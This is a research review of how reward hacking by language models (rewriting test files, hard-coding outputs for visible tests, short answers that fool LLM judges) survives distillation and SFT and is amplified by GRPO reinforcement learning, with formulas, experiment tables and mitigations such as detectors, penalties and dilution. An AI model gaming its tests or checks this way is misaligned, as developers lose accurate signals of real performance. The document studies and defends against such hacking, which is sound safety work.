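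A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. After a text has repeated the same line several times, the teacher also assigns high probability to the next repetition. Its probabilities then nearly match the student's, so the scores are close to zero, which is higher than the negative average elsewhere. Overlong answers also contribute more tokens to training. The student's answers initially averaged about 1,200 tokens, so one that ran to the limit contributed about as many tokens as seven average answers.

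Reverse KL is usually good at removing student habits that the teacher doesn't share, as the previous section showed. But this works only if the teacher gives the habit a low probability in the contexts where it occurs. A teacher that rarely starts to repeat itself may still continue a repetition that the student has started.

The same could happen with hacks that build up gradually. If the student's program already contains special cases for three of the tests, the teacher may assign a fairly high probability to a fourth, although it would never have written the first. A hack that begins with one recognisable choice, such as opening the test file, is less likely to build up this way. If the student opens the file more often than the teacher would, the token where it makes that choice gets a negative score, however well the teacher scores the rest of the hack.

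Cui and colleagues prevented much of the damage by excluding from training any answers that reached the length limit. This raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the sampled answers still contributed. Starting from a student already trained with SFT avoided the collapse altogether and raised accuracy to 16.4%. But the SFT data may itself contain the hacks a developer is worried about.

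Gan and colleagues instead keep only trajectories where the teacher's scores agree with an automatic check of the answer. The teacher's average score over a trajectory must be at least zero if the answer is correct, and at most zero if it is incorrect. This filter raised the mean accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter student on seven mathematics benchmarks from 40.7% to 45.9%. Like rejection sampling, it wouldn't remove successful hacks that the teacher favours.

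### Behaviours that are rare in every context

Fu et al. and Luo et al. both studied behaviours that are the teacher's usual response to a small group of prompts. Their setups resemble a teacher that hacks on most tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. They are quite different from a teacher that hacks on 1% of tasks at random, because honest work never gets a strongly negative score from that teacher.

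Jin and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this second case. They compared a student after on-policy distillation with its Qwen3-8B teacher on competition mathematics, and counted the positions where each model's next-token entropy was at least 1 nat. These made up 18.5% of positions for the teacher but 6.8% for the student. The student therefore concentrated its probability on fewer continuations at many positions where the teacher spread its probability over several.

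The choice between the solution file and the test file isn't one of these points, because its entropy is only 0.056 nats. Jin and colleagues restore some of the lost diversity by adding forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats. This choice would still be trained with reverse KL alone, so their change shouldn't make a clean student any more likely to pick up the hack.

In their successful training runs, Cui and colleagues used two teachers that had become better at mathematics through reinforcement learning, and a student with the same starting point as the teachers. Training raised the student's accuracy, from 20.9% to 37.1% with one of the teachers. But the trained students solved no problem that the original student couldn't solve given enough attempts. The original student solved 73 problems at least once, compared with 65 and 63 for the two trained students. Some solutions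 that were rare in the original student may therefore have become rarer, although the original student had more attempts at some of the problems.

These runs used sampled tokens, so they mostly changed how often the student showed behaviours it already had. A hack that the student almost never attempts should therefore stay rare, at least for as long as most developers train, but one it sometimes attempts can still move towards the teacher's rate.

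The defence that Fu and colleagues propose would also fail to stop a hack that is equally rare on all tasks. They compare the teacher's predictions for a prompt with its predictions for a reworded version, and use the predictions for the reworded version wherever the two differ noticeably. This reduced harmful compliance with the cue from 89% to 15%. But if the teacher has a 1% chance of opening the test file under either wording, the two predictions agree, and the student still trains towards 1%.

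## What do later reinforcement learning and filtering do to a small contaminated share?

Developers often follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward comes from the tests that the hack defeats, a hack receives the same reward as an honest solution.

### From near zero to 96%

Khalifa and colleagues studied this sequence in Countdown-Code, where a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or edit the test that checks it. They first ran reinforcement learning on eight models without any SFT. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

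They then fine-tuned models that had not learned to hack, using five epochs of SFT on o4-mini's 15,599 passing trajectories, about 187 of which were hacks. Next they repeated the reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the test and a smaller one for correct formatting. They used the true reward only to measure the results.

| Model | Hacking after reinforcement learning alone | Hacking after SFT and reinforcement learning |
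|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 80–90% at its peak in training, 96.3% in the final test |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 80–90% at its peak in training |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B | none | below 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | near zero |

The 96.3% comes from greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 85.0% of the time. When it hacked, it nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini did. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without SFT, instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

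In a further run, Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the SFT data and changed nothing else. Qwen2.5-7B's hack rate then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, so the higher rate in the earlier run came from the 1.2% of SFT examples that were hacks.

They don't know why some models resisted, but suggest that differences in earlier training may explain it. EleutherAI also found it harder than expected to produce hacking through reinforcement learning, and suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking from one coding problem to another.

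Right after SFT, all the students hacked at a rate near zero. This is consistent with proportional copying, because a rate of 1.2% looks like zero on a chart that runs to 100%. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured such rates more closely in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* Their hacks were short answers with no solution in them that a language model acting as judge sometimes accepts. They gave each of 14 such answers a share of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% in a set of 2,000 SFT examples, then sampled the student 4,000 times on each of two sets of problems.

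Answers with a 4.0% share appeared about 4% of the time, and answers with larger shares always appeared more often than those with smaller shares. But the rates were not always proportional to the shares: in four other runs, the student produced an answer with a 2.0% share 3.6 to 5.6 times as often as one with a 1.0% share, rather than twice as often.

### Larger contaminated shares

Khalifa and colleagues also trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks. Hacking began latest in the 5% runs for all three models. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every share. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off at about 19% and 40% respectively with 5% hacks, and at 45% to 52% with larger shares.

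Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the share, because all the datasets were the same size. But the number of hacks rose with the share, from 100 to 400, so these runs can't separate their effects. The original data also contained only 187 hacks, less than half of 400, and the paper doesn't explain where the others came from.

Comparison with the first experiment gives their view some support. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on 187 hacks among 15,599 examples, but about 80% of the time after training on 100 hacks among 2,000. The second dataset also contained far fewer honest solutions, which may have left the student worse at the puzzles.

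### How a rare hack comes to dominate

Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem, in this case eight. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If a fraction a of the eight attempts earns the reward, each of these has an advantage of

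√[7(1 − a)/(8a)]

A hack that succeeds where the other seven attempts fail therefore has an advantage of 2.5. If half the group succeeds, the advantage falls to 0.94, and if all eight succeed, it is zero.

The student has to produce a hack before training can reinforce it. If it hacks in 1.2% of attempts, the chance that a group of eight attempts at the same problem includes at least one hack is 1 − 0.988⁸, or 9%. With 32 problems per training step, the student makes 256 attempts and hacks in about three of them. At a rate of one in a million, it would take about 3,900 steps on average to produce one hack.

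With the penalty described earlier for moving away from the starting model, training maximises the average reward minus β times the reverse KL. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible student under this penalty. Let Q₀(y) be the starting probability of output y and R(y) its reward. The derivative of the objective with respect to Q(y), with a constant λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, is zero when

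R(y) − β[ln(Q(y)/Q₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for Q(y) gives the starting probability multiplied by exp(R(y)/β) and rescaled, the same target as in the section on reverse KL. If hacks earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the log-odds of hacking rise by 1/β. The table uses β = 0.1, which adds 10 to the log-odds.

| Rate before reinforcement learning | Groups of eight with at least one hack | Hacks in 300 steps, before any growth | Rate at the optimum |
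|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 9% | 920 | 99.6% |
| 0.12% | 1% | 92 | 96% |
| 0.012% | 0.1% | 9 | 73% |
| One in a million | 0.0008% | 0.08 | 2% |

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that under GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards and a KL penalty, the probability of success converges to a value above its starting point. Success means passing the check, which a student can do by hacking.

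### When honest work earns the same reward

The table gives the optimum for the case where no honest attempt earns any reward. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that the optimum leaves the odds between two equally rewarded outputs unchanged. If half of the honest attempts pass, the optimum removes the failures, and a hack rate of 1.2% rises only to 2.4%.

To reach that optimum, however, the student has to replace its failures with correct solutions, which may require it to get much better at the task. It is easier to learn to open the test file. Suppose the student can change only how often it hacks, and a fraction s of its honest attempts continues to pass. If q₀ is its starting rate, the best rate q satisfies

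ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(q₀/(1 − q₀)) + (1 − s)/β

The table compares the two optima for a starting rate of 1.2% and β = 0.1.

| Honest attempts that pass at the start | Best hack rate if the student can learn to solve the tasks | Best hack rate if it can only change how often it hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 11% | 99% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 64% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 3.2% |

Real students are probably somewhere in between. A weaker penalty makes the second kind of student hack more. With β = 0.01, it would hack 99.6% of the time even if 90% of its honest attempts passed.

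This may explain why hacking displaced honest work in Countdown-Code. After SFT on clean data, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B to a true reward of about 0.78, so it could learn to solve most of the puzzles. The version with contaminated SFT data hacked on almost every puzzle, including those it could have learned to solve.

Li and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the weights that all tasks share. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, using a flawed check that accepted one wrong answer to each problem as well as the right one. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others all 64 had the same one. The check made the same number of mistakes in both cases.

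Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, because the other 63 problems made that answer less likely. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training, but ranged from 2% to 56% across runs. With GRPO, it rose by 66 percentage points in this case. When each problem had a separate copy of the network, sharing a wrong answer made no difference.

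Editing the test file works on every Countdown-Code puzzle, so it resembles the shared wrong answer. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why hacking grew there, but they haven't tested the idea on a large model.

### When the growth starts

Lyu and colleagues predict which hack will grow first from its exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded hacks per training step:

exposure = attempts per step × student's rate × probability that the judge accepts the hack

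In 12 of the 36 main runs, at least one hack rose by five percentage points or more within 300 steps. The hack with the highest exposure was always the first to rise this much. No hack with an exposure below 1.92 did so in these runs. A hack that always passes and starts at 1.2% of attempts has an exposure of 3.1 with 256 attempts per step.

Hacks seeded at 0.3% never became much more common in the 24 runs with the main four judges. At 1.2% they did in 2 of 112 cases, and at 4.0% in 7 of 112, a trend that narrowly missed statistical significance. All nine increases occurred on problems that the original model rarely solved. On easy problems, most groups already contain several correct answers, so a successful hack has a smaller advantage.

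The starting rate of hacking is less informative when the training procedure also changes. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems and noted when hacks made up at least half of the attempts. Some models with a higher starting rate took longer to reach that point. More attempts per problem could make it come sooner, and the learning rate and the order of the problems also affected the timing. Putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders, possibly because the later, harder problems produced few honest successes to compete with the hacks.

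Deng and colleagues used a simulator, fitted to earlier runs, to choose four orders that should delay hacking. In real training, these orders took on average almost twice as long as four ordinary ones to reach the 50% point, and gave slightly better honest performance before then.

### Why maximum likelihood keeps the hack available

Reinforcement learning can amplify a hack only if SFT has left it with enough probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, study when maximum likelihood keeps rare outputs available for later training. They define the coverage profile of a student with distribution Q, trained on data from P, as

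Cov(N) = probability that P(y)/Q(y) ≥ N, for an output y drawn from P

Chen and colleagues measure coverage by the share of the data distribution whose outputs the student makes at least N times less likely than they are in the data. A low share means good coverage. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, a method that samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They say some form of coverage is probably necessary for reinforcement learning too.

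A low forward KL guarantees good coverage, but the bound is weak:

Cov(N) ≤ KL(P || Q)/ln(N/e), for N greater than e

With a KL of 1 nat, as in the earlier example of a 1,000-token trajectory, the bound allows 28% of the teacher's outputs to be at least 100 times less probable under the student than under the teacher. A hack that makes up 1% of the teacher's outputs could easily be among them.

Chen and colleagues prove a better bound for models trained by maximum likelihood. One term shrinks in proportion to 1/ln N, the other depends only on coarse differences between the possible models, and neither grows directly with output length. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, longer outputs increased the final KL but not the final Cov(16). The theorem assumes that one of the possible models matches the data distribution exactly and that training finds the maximum-likelihood model.

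Their simplest example has only two outcomes, such as hacking and honest work. A student that matches its data then loses the hack completely only if the data happens to contain no hacks, which is likely only when hacking is very rare. With 10,000 trajectories, the probability of having no examples is 5% for a behaviour with a frequency of 0.03% and practically zero for one with a frequency of 1%.

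Chen and colleagues focus on rare good answers, which later training can make common. Their argument should also apply to hacks, because the loss does not distinguish hacks from good answers.

### Hacking spreads to other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. They gave the models up to three tests for each problem and used the model GPT-5 nano to judge whether solutions that passed these tests had cheated, for example by returning the expected values.

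Cheating rose from 3% of passing solutions in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after SFT and reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after SFT but reached 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the three models ended at 10% to 14%.

The models had trained on trajectories that rewrote a test, but on HumanEval they wrote code for the visible tests instead. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the check. The percentages are approximate because GPT-5 nano's agreement with human annotators ranged from moderate to substantial.

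### Stopping the growth

Khalifa and colleagues tried several ways to prevent hacking from growing in Qwen2.5-7B. All of them kept it below 20%, but their effects on honest performance differed greatly.

| Measure | True reward | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to touch the test | falls to zero | nothing further |
| Milder instruction | settles near 0.4 | nothing further |
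| Inoculation prompting | falls early, then partly recovers | knowledge of the hack |
| Lower reward for hacks | recovers and keeps rising | a check for edited files on every attempt |
| Removing all hacks before SFT | about 0.78, the highest | an exact check of the true reward, once |

With inoculation, where the hack is requested during training, the model hacked almost every time the request was present and almost never when it was absent.

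The lower reward was the usual 1 point for a hack minus 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger deductions worked better, and they also reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. But a hack still earned more than a failed attempt. If one attempt in a group is a hack and the other seven fail, standard GRPO gives the hack an advantage of 2.5 with any of these deductions, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. The deduction helps only when the group also contains an honest solution, so some hacking could persist on problems the model can't solve.

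### Filtering out the hacks

Most developers can't compute the true reward of every trajectory, and filtering on test results alone can raise the contaminated share, as the first section showed. The share rises more when fewer honest attempts succeed. If 10,000 attempts include 100 hacks that all pass the tests, the share rises from 1% to 1.6% when 6,000 honest attempts succeed, and to 9.1% when 1,000 do. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini passed nearly every test, so the filter removed about 400 of the 16,000 trajectories and barely changed the share.

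A hack detector can do much better. Suppose it catches 90% of the hacks and wrongly discards 2% of the honest trajectories. In the Countdown-Code data, 19 of the 187 hacks would remain among about 15,100 trajectories, lowering their share from 1.2% to about 0.12%. The detector would also discard about 310 honest trajectories, nearly twice as many as the hacks it caught.

The tenth of the hacks that remains is probably skewed towards the kinds the detector misses. For example, a detector that looks for edits to test files will miss programs that handle only the tested inputs. Reinforcement learning can then amplify this subtler hack, and the same detector will miss it again.

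Lyu and colleagues saw one hack replace another in this way when they repeated some of their runs with a rule that rejected one of the hacks. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the hack that had originally taken off first. A different hack then took off, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

The effect of a repair also depends on which mistakes it removes. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their flawed multiplication check that each removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. The first removed a wrong answer that the check accepted on every problem, and the second removed wrong answers that it accepted on only one problem each. True accuracy was 38 percentage points higher with the first repair than with the second at the higher of two learning rates, and 8 points higher at the lower rate.

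### Diluting the hacks

Adding honest trajectories lowers the contaminated share without a detector. Reducing the 187 hacks in Countdown-Code to 0.12% of the data would take about 140,000 more honest trajectories on the same kinds of task. The student's target rate would then be the same as after filtering.

Dilution, however, leaves all 187 hacks in the data, so the student has about ten times as many examples of how to complete a hack as it would after filtering. The added trajectories must also cover the situations in which the teacher hacks, or the rate of hacking in those situations stays the same.

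### No share is safe for every later use

Cutting the share tenfold may make very little difference if reinforcement learning continues for long enough. When only the hack earns a reward and β is 0.1, starting at 0.12% instead of 1.2% lowers the optimal share from 99.6% to 96%. To keep the optimal share below 1%, the student would have to start below about one in two million.

A lower starting rate helps more in a short run. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the step at which a hack took off was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. With the same training procedure, a hack at 0.12% should therefore need about ten times as many steps to take off as one at 1.2%. But a developer who samples ten times as many attempts per step restores the original exposure.

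Even without reinforcement learning, a student that hacks in 0.12% of its attempts will do so about 1,200 times in a million tasks. The earlier experiments with filtered data showed that removing every visible hack doesn't guarantee a rate of zero.

### Estimating very small hack rates

To confirm with 95% confidence that a student hacks less than once in two million attempts, a developer sampling directly would need about six million attempts without a single hack. EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with fewer samples by using importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects the estimate accordingly.

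The method starts the student's reasoning with a passage, supplied by another model, that is likely to lead to a hack. It weights each resulting hack by the student's probability of writing the passage divided by the other model's probability of writing it. Suppose the other model writes a certain passage 10% of the time, the student would write it once in 100,000 attempts, and half of the student's continuations hack. The passage's estimated contribution to the student's hack rate is then 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.00001/0.1), or five in a million, and a few dozen attempts are enough for a rough estimate.

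EleutherAI trained the student, GPT-OSS-20B, on some kinds of hack and tested it on others. EleutherAI took the openings from a copy of the student that it had fine-tuned on examples of hacks that contained no reasoning. When this copy reasoned before answering, its reasoning often led to hacks but still resembled the student's own. The table compares the estimates with direct sampling at several points in training.

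| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early estimates were too low by factors of several hundred to about 100,000. An estimate can exceed 100% because a few attempts with very large weights can dominate the average.

The early estimates failed because the chosen openings expressed an intention to cheat, while most early hacks arose without one. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning in 62.5% of the directly sampled hacks contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass".

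The trend in the estimates was more informative than their size. EleutherAI used the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of hack would later exceed 10%, and the trend ranked all six that did above all ten that didn't. But eight of those ten came from models trained on data without the hacks, so they were easy to tell apart from the six. The experiment also used SFT instead of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the trend would give a useful warning before a hack becomes common during reinforcement learning.
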